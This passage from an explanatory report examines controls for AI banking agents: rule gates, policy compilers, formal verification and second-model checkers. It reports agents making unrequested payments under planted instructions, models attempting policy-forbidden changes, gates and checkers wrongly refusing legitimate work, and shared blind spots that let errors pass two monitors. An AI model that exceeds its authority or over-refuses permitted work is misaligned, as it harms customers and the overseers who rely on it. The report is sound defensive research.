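Progent's failures show the same weakness as Alder's case. Of its 16 failures, 12 came from two tasks in which the customer asked the agent to pay a bill, and the other four involved refunds. In all 16, the customer's request didn't include the account number, so a policy drafted from the request couldn't restrict that number.

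Shi and colleagues got better results in their own test, which covered all four AgentDojo settings with GPT-4o. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though every wider policy was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero. The two tests used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other.

The comparison by Yu and colleagues also warrants caution. They ran the competing system themselves and haven't released their own gate's code. AgentDojo has no written policy, so they wrote one and revised it after seeing how the agent did on ordinary tasks. The 70.8% is therefore not a result on unseen tasks.

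Some payments were wrong even when the attack success rate was zero. In 8 of the 288 cases, the agent responded to the planted instructions by paying someone already in the transaction history. The rules allowed these payments, which totalled 710 dollars, but the attacker gained nothing. With a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, attack success again fell to zero, but 11 of 140 cases included such payments, worth 41,250 dollars. Of this, 40,000 dollars went out in four instalments in a task where the customer had only asked a question.

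The third rule should have stopped these payments, since the customer hadn't asked for them. But its code treated any payment to a known payee as requested. Yu and colleagues think the rule should tie each payment to a specific request, but they haven't tested this. In the Alder example, R3 does something similar by comparing the payee and amount with the application. It wouldn't stop a second identical payment, because that requires a record of what the bank has already paid.

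The gate cost far more in some of AgentDojo's other settings.

| Setting | Attack success, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3%, 0.0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
| Workplace chat | 70.5%, 0.0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

In the chat tasks, the agent often has to act on something it has read, such as a link a colleague posted. The gate blocks the link because the user never named it. Customers in AgentDojo's banking tasks mostly pay people they name or have paid before. A bank whose agents pay regular suppliers might see few false refusals. One whose agents process invoices from new suppliers could see many, and would need enough staff to make the calls.

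### Will better models make gates unnecessary?

Better models are more resistant to attacks. In tests of Progent, attacks on agents without any defence succeeded 6.8% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4 and 39.9% of the time with GPT-4o. One objection to deterministic gates is that, if this trend continues, banks will soon maintain thousands of rules to prevent errors that agents no longer make.

But models can exceed their authority even when nobody attacks them. Reddy and colleagues also ran their airline test with GPT-5.2, a far stronger model than GPT-4o mini, though no longer the newest. The model had been given the policy but still attempted changes the policy forbade. The gates refused at least one call in 43 of 250 runs, and the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with them. Some of the refusals may have been mistaken, and the gates made results worse on three tasks. The experiment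 was small, with an interval from 0.4 to 20.8 points for the gain, and nobody has repeated it. Still, it strongly suggests that even capable models don't always follow the rules they receive.

Even a much lower error rate may not be enough for payments. If a bank's agents make 10,000 calls a day and break a rule once in every 10,000 calls, they would break it about once a day. A correct gate blocks the forbidden call every time, and the bank can show this by testing the code.

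A better model also can't use information it doesn't have. If a forged invoice looks exactly like a real one, a better agent has no more evidence about Corbin's account than a worse one. It may be more likely to notice that the number needs confirmation, but someone still has to confirm it.

Better models may make some gates more practical. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will interfere less with ordinary tasks as models improve at planning and writing code. Running the rules already takes little computing time. The NOMOS gate averaged 3 microseconds per decision, so keeping a sanctions rule that hasn't blocked anything for a year adds very little load. Writing the rules correctly and updating them when the policy changes takes more effort.

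## Where do the gate's rules come from, and how are faulty ones found?

A programmer could write rules R1 to R5 for Alder's payment by hand, but coding a whole lending policy is a much bigger job. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, describes the corporate lending principles of Austria's Erste Bank. The principles run to 50 pages and 90 numbered paragraphs, and refer to 38 other documents. The bank also updates its policies regularly, so someone would have to keep revising the code.

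A language model can draft the rules faster, but the gate's code will enforce a faulty rule exactly as written. An employee who reads "authenticate the user before any action" understands that looking up the customer's record is part of authentication. But when Yu and colleagues had a model translate a similar clause for a simulated shop, it produced a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, until the agent had authenticated the customer. Under that rule, the agent could never have done anything.

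### From a sentence to a rule

The NOMOS gate gets its rules from a compiler, a program that turns a written policy into enforceable rules. Before it can run, a person has to list the conditions that the gate can test, such as "the customer has confirmed" or "the ticket is basic economy". Yu and colleagues used 34 conditions across three customer-service domains. For each one, the person also records which tools can satisfy it and which arguments it reads. The compiler then makes four passes:

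1. **Split.** Ordinary code divides the policy into clauses and notes the section each one came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model reads each clause and proposes candidate rules. A candidate names the tools to block and picks a condition from the list. The model does this five times for the whole policy.
3. **Check.** Ordinary code compares each candidate with the definitions of the tools, and repairs or rejects the defective ones. It then keeps the rules that a majority of the five runs support.
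4. **Output.** Code writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence behind it, and a report of every repair and rejection.

For example, the airline's policy states, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The compiler turns this into a rule that blocks the flight-change tool for basic economy reservations.

The fixed list prevents a serious error in which a rule comes out backwards and blocks what the policy allows. This happened with some rules in an earlier version, where the model could word them freely. Now the model can only complete the phrase "block when", and code works out whether the result is a prohibition or a precondition. However, a clause can't become a rule if its condition isn't on the list.

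### Rules that can't work

The model proposed 79 candidates for the airline and 53 for the shop. The checks found structural defects in 29 of the airline's candidates (37%) and 7 of the shop's (13%). The defective candidates all named real tools, so a quick reader could easily have missed the defects.

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a tool needed to satisfy it | Customer lookup requires authentication, which requires customer lookup | 0 | 4 |
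| The rule demands confirmation for reading | The customer must approve a flight status check | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | An insurance condition on the flight-change tool | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing can satisfy the rule | Authentication is required, but no tool performs it | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and code can't narrow it | A compensation rule that names no tool | 11 | 2 |

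Code can repair some of these defects. It fixed the authentication rule by removing the two lookup tools from the list of blocked tools. Of the 79 airline rules and 53 retail rules first proposed, 10 and 5 remained. Most of the reduction came from merging duplicates. The model read each policy five times and proposed many rules repeatedly, so the compiler merged 42 airline duplicates and 45 retail ones. The vote removed another three airline rules and one retail rule.

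Yu and colleagues also ran the compiler on a separate set of candidates with all the checks switched off. Eight of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules it produced could not function. With the checks on, none of the rules had such a defect. This is unsurprising, because the test looked for the same kinds of defect that the checks remove.

A larger model made similar mistakes. One of its airline rules required authentication before any of the 14 tools could run, but the airline has no authentication tool, so the gate would have refused every call.

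The check for rules that block themselves looks at one rule at a time, so it can miss rules that conflict with each other. Suppose Alder's bank has these two:

- The agent may request approval for a loan only after a call-back has confirmed the supplier's account.
- Staff may make a call-back only for a loan that an officer has approved.

Each rule makes sense alone, but together they stop every loan that needs a call-back. Yu and colleagues wrote two rules that deadlock in this way, and their gate loaded them without reporting a problem.

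### Replaying the rules on past cases

A rule can also pass every mechanical check and still misstate the policy. In the telecom tasks, the policy requires the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler turned this into a rule that blocks payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying the rule over recordings of successful conversations in which the agent had worked without a gate. They calculated what the gate would have done at each call and found that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. Their compiler flags any rule that would refuse at least 90% of the calls to a particular tool.

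The same rule also covered the tool that resumes a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. Deleting the rule would have removed a useful protection there, so the right repair was to stop applying it to payment requests.

Replaying past cases needs no language model and shows exactly what the gate would have decided, because its decision depends only on the recorded facts. Banks have plenty of past cases, but can replay only those whose records include the facts the gate needs. If a model misread the sanctions policy and wrote the rule "refuse a payment if the supplier has been screened", a replay of last year's supplier payments would show that the gate would have refused nearly all of them.

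However, the replay is only as reliable as the past cases. In successful airline conversations, the confirmation rule would have refused 5 of 6 bookings, just under the 90% threshold. Yu and colleagues kept the rule because most refusals of this kind occurred when the agent made a second change without a new confirmation. A correct rule would also refuse many past cases if a bank's staff had often skipped a required check. Someone therefore has to read the refused cases before deciding whether the rule or the past practice was wrong.

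Replaying successful cases also can't reveal a missing rule, because a missing rule doesn't block any calls. It can't test the rules for tools that don't appear in the records either. For example, none of the successful airline conversations used the tool that issues compensation certificates.

### Fewer violations, or just fewer actions?

Yu and colleagues then tested the compiled rules on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, with a small open-weight model as the agent. They counted violations using a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for airline tasks and 11 for retail, so that they weren't judging the gate by its own rules.

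| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 250 | 250 | 456 | 456 |
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Calls that followed it | 119 | 113 | 423 | 542 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

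With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many state-changing calls. The number that followed the policy hardly changed, from 119 to 113, so by this count nearly all of the calls it no longer made were violations. This comparison matters because a violation rate can also fall simply because an agent does less.

That conclusion depends on how strictly one reads the policy, which requires the customer's confirmation before a change. The count above requires a new confirmation for each change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline's violation rate without the gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%. On this reading, about 223 calls followed the policy without the gate and 113 did with it, so the gate also prevented many acceptable changes.

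Task success is a useful check because an agent that stops doing its job should complete fewer tasks. The airline agent's task success rose by 8.4 points, but this gain is uncertain, with an interval from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 18.0. Its consistency improved more clearly, with pass^3 rising from 23% to 37%.

But an airline agent can often succeed without changing anything, for instance when a customer demands a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the gate, the success rate of a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, yet the model made only 28 state-changing calls in 250 conversations. It completed 117 tasks, so at least 89 of them involved no change. Much of the gate's benefit for this model therefore probably came from preventing changes when none should have been made.

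The retail results are better evidence that a gate can reduce violations while the agent keeps making changes. The agent made nearly as many changes as before, and far fewer of them broke the policy. It completed slightly fewer tasks, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The share of tasks completed without a violation rose by 6.8 percentage points, though this gain nearly disappears if one confirmation can cover several changes.

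These rates count only violations of the clauses in the hand-written rules. An audit found that the hand-written rules for retail had left out two clauses, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. After Yu and colleagues added them, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the compiler had missed the same two clauses and the gate let through calls that broke them. A bank could easily miss clauses in the same way if the same people write both the gate's rules and the test.

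The study is a preprint from the company Corners, which has published the rules and hand-written checks but not the compiler. Neither domain is banking. A lender running a similar test should also count how many legitimate loans and payments still go through.

### What do stronger methods guarantee?

Other researchers use more complex methods to translate policies or check the result. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system whose rules are written in Datalog, a logic language from database research. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a model write the policy as a program and uses a second program to prove that the first meets a formal contract. ToolGuard, by Zwerdling and colleagues, relies on generated tests. *AutoCedar* (2026) produces rules in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon for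 specifying who may do what. Winston and colleagues pass each tool call to a constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

| Method | What it can guarantee | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Each rule is free of certain structural defects | A person prepares the conditions; a model makes 40 calls per policy |
| FORGE | No action runs if the Datalog policy denies it, provided the monitor sees every action and has the right facts | Software must record every relevant message, call and result; people must validate the translation |
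| VeriGuard | The program meets its formal contract | Someone must confirm that the contract is right; a model supplies the program's inputs at each check |
| ToolGuard | The code passes its tests | A model writes the test examples and repeatedly repairs the code |
| AutoCedar | The policy meets a formal target | People must review the material from which the system derives the target |
| Solver on each call | The call satisfies the stated constraints | People guide the translation; the solver runs at every call |

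The ToolGuard and solver entries rely on the account by Yu and colleagues, who argue that their own lighter checks catch the structural defects they observed. They haven't compared NOMOS with these systems in the same test.

Datalog rules can be short. A sanctions rule for Alder's bank might look like this:

```
Deny(a) :- SupplierPayment(a), not PayeeScreened(a).
```

This rule denies action *a* if it is a supplier payment and nothing shows that the bank has screened the payee. Datalog treats anything it can't derive from the recorded facts as false, so screening works like a precondition for the payment. Before anyone uses the policy, software can also search it for contradictions and redundant rules.

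None of these methods can guarantee that the formal version means the same as the original sentence. Suppose the bank's policy requires approval from an officer whose limit covers the loan, but a model translates this into a contract that requires approval from any officer. The model then writes code that checks only for an officer's approval. The proof succeeds because the code does what the contract requires, but a branch officer with a limit of 100,000 dollars could now approve Alder's 250,000 dollar loan.

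Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that users must validate the contract themselves. *interwhen* (2026) has a similar gap, since a model writes both the specification and the code that is then proved consistent with it. Proofs are still valuable for complicated rules, where testing may miss an unusual combination of inputs. But in one VeriGuard test, average attack success had already fallen from 53.5% to zero before the proof stage, so the test gives no evidence that the proof stopped additional attacks. Most of the improvement came from generating the code, and the rest from clarifying the request and running tests.

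VeriGuard also depends on a language model while the agent works, to read the agent's data and fill in the program's inputs, such as the payee and the amount. If the model reads the wrong account number from an invoice, even a proven program will then check the wrong number.

For FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking the translation for policy requirements that no rule covers and for rules that the policy doesn't justify. The second check would help if a model turned "adequate collateral" into a minimum of 80% that appears nowhere in the policy. These checks reduce the risk of a bad translation but don't prove that the translation is correct.

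Measurements suggest that models translate written policies into rules fairly well but still make errors that would matter to a bank. In *AutoCedar*, the system's policy was equivalent to the reference in 89% of 200 cases, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that a model translated the airline policy into 16 rules in a single call, and that the rules gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. A bank would want to know which verdict was wrong and how much money that error could cost.

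Solvers can help find conflicts between rules, such as the one over call-backs and approvals. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates tests for agents, encodes what must be true before and after each tool call over a series of steps. A solver compares this description with the compliance checks. If they conflict, the solver returns a sequence of calls that demonstrates the conflict. An employee who can't read formal logic could follow a sequence such as "request approval, refused; request call-back, refused".

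In FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues ran the airline and retail tasks with stronger agents than those in the NOMOS tests: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On average, enforcement raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 points on the airline tasks, while Gemini lost 1.5. Gemini's pass^4 also fell, from 76% to 68%, so a bank shouldn't assume a gate will improve every agent's performance. The monitor typically took less than a millisecond to authorise a call.

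### A trial on real loan applications

During an internship at Erste Bank, Voboril built a prototype that checks loan applications against the bank's policy. It first extracts rules from the policy, and experts can correct these rules before they're used. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compares each application with each rule, so the prototype isn't a deterministic gate. It advises reviewers and doesn't block anything.

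The extraction was consistent across five runs. The model found 37 different rules, and 33 of them appeared every time, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. The prototype applied a final set of 36 rules to 11 real applications, which had 13 known policy exceptions in total. A policy exception is a departure from the policy that the bank may allow if staff document it.

The prototype flagged 11 of the 13 cases. In one of the two it missed, it detected the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned the exception. In the other, it failed to determine whether conditions listed at the end of the application belonged to the new loan or an earlier one. It also found problems that earlier reviews had overlooked, such as missing collateral.

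Voboril reports that the prototype also tends to flag too much, but the number of false alarms is unknown because an expert examined only selected findings. Across the 396 checks, the prototype reported 41 policy exceptions and 38 breaches, or about seven per application. Some were correct, and some were the same problem reported under several rules. The bank would need a full breakdown of these findings to decide whether the prototype saves its reviewers time. It would also need to test applications with no known exceptions, since all 11 in this sample had some.

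The prototype skips paragraphs on approval authority and two-person review of decisions because these don't concern the content of an application. A gate can easily enforce many rules of this kind, such as the officer's limit in R4. The prototype could therefore look for gaps in the application, while a gate checks approvals before any money moves.

### Clauses that resist translation

Many credit policies contain phrases such as "adequate collateral", which can partly be turned into numbers. Erste Bank's policy sets a minimum collateral coverage for each customer rating. Suppose Alder's bank requires collateral worth at least 60% of the loan, and Alder offers the new cutting machine. At its purchase price of 250,000 dollars, the machine covers 100% of the loan. If the bank could get only 140,000 dollars for it in a forced sale, it covers 56%. Code can do the division, but someone has to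 decide which value to use and whether the estimate is credible.

Other phrases have a similar mix of facts and judgement. These clauses are invented but typical.

| Clause | What code can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Adequate collateral" | The recorded value meets the minimum coverage | What the machine would really sell for |
| "Sufficient cash flow" | Last year's cash flow covers the loan payments | Whether last year is a good guide to the next five |
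| "Experienced management" | How long Reyes has run the company | Whether she can manage a larger workshop |
| "Exceptions where justified" | Someone with authority has signed a written reason | Whether the reason is good |

Two of the prototype's 396 checks ended in a request for manual review. One concerned a rule requiring the borrower to put in its own money up front, and the other involved unclear requirements for capital and cash flow. Another 25 checks lacked information, mainly because it was in documents the prototype couldn't access. Better access would solve many of these cases, but it wouldn't clarify ambiguous requirements.

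The bank can still write a gate rule for a vague clause, such as one that requires adequate collateral. The rule can require a record in which a named officer states that the collateral is adequate and gives its value and the reason. The gate then checks that the record exists, is recent and covers the loan in question. This prevents the agent from skipping the officer's judgement but doesn't ensure that the judgement is correct.

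### Who should approve the rules?

The financial rules described earlier don't name a role that must approve a gate's rules. The closest precedent is the US market access rule, which requires a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's trading controls every year. The US guidance on models excludes simple deterministic rules, so a bank can't assume that its model validation team will review a gate's rules.

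The person responsible for the written policy should approve the rules based on it, for example the head of credit policy for lending rules. Turning a policy into code often means choosing between two reasonable readings, and a programmer shouldn't make such a choice alone. The airline's violation rate changed by nearly 30 percentage points depending on whether one confirmation could cover several changes. A programmer still has to confirm that the code implements the chosen reading. Under the maker-checker principle, neither the person who drafted a rule nor the agent it restricts should be able to put it into force.

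Researchers often also have people review the rules. For *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model drafted rules for three τ²-bench domains, and people corrected them before the experiment. The final set had 45 rules, two of them stricter than the written policy. A bank may have good reasons to make its rules stricter than its policy, but it should do so knowingly, because this will cause false refusals.

Along with each rule, approvers should see the policy sentence behind it and some past cases it would have refused. They should also see which parts of the policy produced no rule. In the NOMOS test, the model proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline's policy and 8 of the 12 in the shop's. Some sections may not need a rule, but someone should confirm this.

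Even a careful reviewer can miss an error when a rule appears to match the policy sentence it came from. In Yu and colleagues' study, a compiled rule blocked the flight-change tool for every basic economy ticket, based on the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." But another clause lets these customers change cabin if they keep the same flights, and the agent uses the same tool for that, so the rule wrongly refused upgrades. The researchers' hand-written rule contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules didn't reveal it. They found it only when they checked individual refusals against the full policy. After launch, a bank should check a sample of its gate's refusals in the same way and send any mistaken ones to the person who approved the rule.

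## When does a second model help as a checker?

Some policy clauses can't become reliable rules because they depend on what people mean. Suppose Alder's bank requires the customer to agree to the final loan terms before the agent requests approval. The agent sends Dana Reyes the terms, and she replies, "Fine, but let me ask my accountant about the five years first." Code that searches for words of agreement would find "fine" and record her consent. A model checker, a second language model that judges the proposed call, would probably classify her reply as not yet agreeing.

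A second model can also check a stated reason against the file. A request for an exception to the credit policy might attribute Alder's bad year to a flood, while the accounts show that sales began to fall two years earlier. A gate can confirm only that a signed reason exists. For a vague clause such as "experienced management", the model can search the file for supporting evidence and report if there is none.

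*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) sorts the 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy by the information needed to check them. Fourteen need only the arguments of the tool call. Another 10 need only the result of an earlier lookup, which a gate with a log can read. The remaining 19 (44%) depend on the conversation.

Code can only approximate these checks. In the banking tests of the NOMOS gate by Yu and colleagues, a change other than a payment counted as requested if the customer's messages contained a verb such as "update" or "pay", or pointed the agent to a document. This rule shows that the customer asked for some change, but not which one.

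### PolicyGuard: a checklist and the whole conversation

PolicyGuard works as follows:

1. Before launch, a language model turns the policy into a checklist for each state-changing tool. The list for booking a flight includes whether the agent offered insurance and whether the customer confirmed the full details.
2. When the agent proposes a state-changing call, the software holds it and sends the checker the call, the policy, the checklist and the whole conversation, including tool results. Read-only calls run without a check.
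3. The checker marks each item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call.
4. If it blocks the call, the agent receives a short message naming the missing step and can try again.

Kang and colleagues tested this on the 50 airline tasks, with four trials per task and the same model as both agent and checker. They compared this setup with the agent alone and with ToolGuard, whose generated code has no access to the conversation. The table shows pass^4, the share of tasks completed in all four trials.

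| Model | Agent alone | With ToolGuard | With PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Nearly all of PolicyGuard's gain over the agent alone came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse the customer's request. With the checker, all three models handled all 24 correctly in every trial, up from 18, 23 and 18 without it. In the 26 tasks that required a legitimate change, GPT-5.4 stayed at 5 successes and Gemini at 6, while Claude rose from 13 to 15. In the retail and telecom tasks, where only GPT-5.4 was tested, pass^4 rose by about one percentage point.

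The checker needed to read the conversation. When Kang and colleagues removed it from a version without the checklist, the agent completed none of 104 runs that required a change, compared with 26% when the checker could read it. Success on these tasks fell from 44% to 29% when they removed the policy text and strictly enforced every checklist item, because the checker could no longer tell when an item didn't apply.

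When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own proposed calls using the same policy and checklist, pass^4 rose from 46% to 50%. With a separate checker running the same model, it reached 58%. The difference between the two reviews is only four tasks, but it suggests that a separate review can help even without a different model. With GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, as the checker, pass^4 was 52%.

A bank can learn from the checker's mistakes. In one case, the checker accepted the agent's claim that a $200 gift card covered a $192 fare difference, but the payment tool rejected the card because its balance was too low. In another, the customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the checker blocked the call because the reply wasn't simply "yes". The generated checklist also listed three free bags for some customers when the policy allowed four.

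Two earlier designs also use a model to guard an agent, but Kang and colleagues report that neither was built to interpret a long customer conversation. ShieldAgent (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) turns policy documents into probabilistic rules and checks sequences of web actions against them. GuardAgent (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write and run checking code for each request.

### PolicyGuide: help before the agent goes wrong

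A checker that waits for a state-changing call can't prevent mistakes in earlier steps. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) therefore uses a model to turn the policy into a workflow graph, a map of the required steps and the branches between them. Before the agent answers each customer message, the checker works out which steps are complete and tells the agent what to do next. Ordinary code, rather than the checker, stores the current position in the graph.

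Parts of the system were removed to find out which ones helped. All results are pass^4 scores with GPT-5.4, and the retail and telecom columns use 40 tasks each.

| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46% | 57.5% | 25% |
| Agent with the graph in its instructions, no checker | 48% | 35% | 32.5% |
| Separate checker with the written policy, no graph | 52% | 57.5% | 35% |
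| Separate checker with the graph | 62% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

Giving the agent the graph without a checker helped little and made the retail results much worse. Using the graph and a checker together worked best, especially in telecom, where 54% of the policy's requirements depend on the outcome of another step, compared with fewer than 5% in the other two domains. On the full set of 114 retail tasks, the gain over the agent alone was only 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

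Loan processing also follows ordered steps, but code can enforce a fixed order, such as sanctions screening before scoring. PolicyGuide would probably be more useful when the next step depends on what the customer says, for example when the agent is trying to find out why Alder had a bad year.

PolicyGuide doesn't reliably block unauthorised calls, however. After each customer message, it stops the first state-changing call that the workflow doesn't authorise, but if the agent ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call, it goes through. If the checker fails, the agent continues without it. Kang and colleagues say that PolicyGuide should not be the sole control for high-stakes actions. PolicyGuide also made conversations take about 5.5 to 5.8 times as long and added 34 to 56 cents to the cost of each.

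### What does a model checker cost?

Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard, which uses a model as the checker, and compared it with their NOMOS gate in 250 simulated airline conversations. Their version of PolicyGuard needed 347 model calls and increased the average running time by 74%, from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds. The NOMOS gate makes no model calls and takes microseconds per decision. Task success didn't differ significantly between the two.

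This comparison comes from a competing system, and the original PolicyGuard might have run faster. But the PolicyGuard paper also reports that the checker slowed tasks down. Compared with no checker, tasks took 40% longer with GPT-5.4, 49% longer with Claude and 66% longer with Gemini. With GPT-5.4, the checker added only about one cent per conversation.

The cent and 13 seconds that a check adds don't matter for a 250,000-dollar loan. False refusals could be a bigger problem. In the airline tasks that required a change, PolicyGuard with GPT-5.4 blocked 95 of 233 attempted changes. Some of these blocks were correct because the agent had skipped a step, but the counts don't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

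### Why two checks can be little better than one

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss a given error 1% of the time (10% × 10%). In the hypothetical bank with 50 wrong calls a day, one checker would let through five a day, and the two together would let through one every two days.

Now suppose that 5% of errors are invisible to both checkers, perhaps because both models misunderstand the same clause. The joint miss rate can't fall below 5%, however well they do on the rest. If each checker misses a share $m$ of all errors, a share $s$ is invisible to both, and their other misses are independent, then

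$$\text{joint miss rate} = s + \frac{(m-s)^2}{1-s}.$$

With $m = 0.10$ and $s = 0.05$, both checkers miss about 5.3% of errors, or 2.6 errors a day in the hypothetical bank. The second checker catches only 47% of the errors that get past the first, instead of 90%. Adding a third checker with the same blind spot would reduce the combined miss rate only to about 5.01%.

If the agent and its checker run the same model, a misreading that leads the agent to propose a wrong payment may also lead the checker to approve it. The checker's average accuracy on a general test could then overstate how well it catches the agent's errors.

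### How often do models make the same mistake?

Different language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. This is a concern for banks that expect better models to be better independent checkers.

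Models also make the same errors in more specialised work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

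These figures can't simply replace $s$ in the formula because they describe how similar models' wrong answers are, not what share of an agent's errors two checkers would both miss. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to measuring that share, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. In one pair of reviews, Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written the material, found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They both missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. The two models were therefore partly redundant, though each found errors that the other missed.

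### Making the second check more independent

The best evidence for using a checker from another model family comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 37 open models on maths, logic and knowledge questions. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different family than the model that produced the answer, and least when a model checked itself. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. Checking a tool call against a bank's policy is a different task, and PolicyGuard's main tests always used the same model for the agent and the checker, so they don't show what another family would add.

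The checker also has to be good enough at finding errors. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company did no better overall than Claude reviewing its own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested models on difficult maths, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own answers, but GPT-5 was also worse at spotting Gemini's errors than its own. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker checker, couldn't identify the stronger models' errors.

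**Separate evidence.** Two models that read the same forged invoice will both see the account ending 9071, even if different companies made the models. The bank can make the checker less dependent on the invoice by giving it its own access to the application, the approval system and the call-back log. Kang and colleagues suggest letting PolicyGuard's checker use a restricted read-only tool. This might have caught the gift card error, but they haven't tested it.

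**No access to the agent's argument.** There is only weak evidence that hiding the agent's explanation from the checker helps. The reason to hide it is that an agent that has misunderstood the policy may explain its mistake persuasively. Song found that Claude scored 28.6% when it reviewed its work in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session where it had produced the work, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. The difference wasn't significant. Withholding the original request as well improved the scores of two weaker reviewers by 2 to 3 points but didn't help GPT-5.4, and Song didn't test whether these changes were significant. The material was in Korean, and software matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors without a human audit, so small differences mean little.

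Hiding too much from the checker would do harm, since PolicyGuard's checker was useless for required changes when it could not see the conversation. A reasonable design would give the checker the customer's messages, the terms the agent presented and the tool results, but leave out the agent's reasons for the proposed call. None of these experiments tested that combination.

### Which checks justify a second model?

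A second model is worth its cost when a mistake is expensive, the answer depends on the meaning of text, and the text is available to the checker. Alder's loan contains several kinds of question:

| Question | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| Does the payment exceed the officer's limit? | Code |
| Has the bank screened Corbin for sanctions? | Code |
| Did Reyes agree to the final terms without conditions? | A second model, if her agreement is only in the conversation |
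| Does the flood explain the bad year? | A second model to point out contradictions, and an officer to decide |
| Is the collateral adequate? | Code for the minimum, a second model to find missing evidence, and an officer to judge the value |
| Does the account on the invoice really belong to Corbin? | A call-back |

The evidence is strongest for questions like the one about Reyes's agreement, because the airline tests included many requirements of this kind. It is much weaker for credit judgements, where Voboril's trial at Erste Bank covered only 11 applications. The bank can also make some judgements unnecessary. If Reyes accepts the terms on a form that shows the loan's amount, rate and length, code can check for her acceptance, so the bank doesn't need a model to interpret her messages.

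When a bank uses both a gate and a model checker, a call should run only if both allow it. The model can then stop a call that the gate allows, but it can't approve one that the gate refuses. If it could, a fraudster would only need to persuade the model. When simulated customers in the PolicyGuard test falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the number of tasks the agent handled correctly in all four trials fell from 24 to 21. A gate that checks for approval in the bank's approval system would ignore the claim.

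The model's approval also doesn't supply what the gate found missing. If the gate holds the payment to 9071 because nobody has confirmed the account, the account is still unconfirmed even if a second model judges that the invoice looks genuine. Requiring both checks to approve a call increases false refusals. If the gate wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate calls and the model wrongly refuses 5%, together they could refuse up to 7%. If the gate's rule is wrong, as it was for the airline's cabin upgrades, the bank should correct the rule instead of letting a model make exceptions to it.

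## How can a whole chain of approvals be checked?

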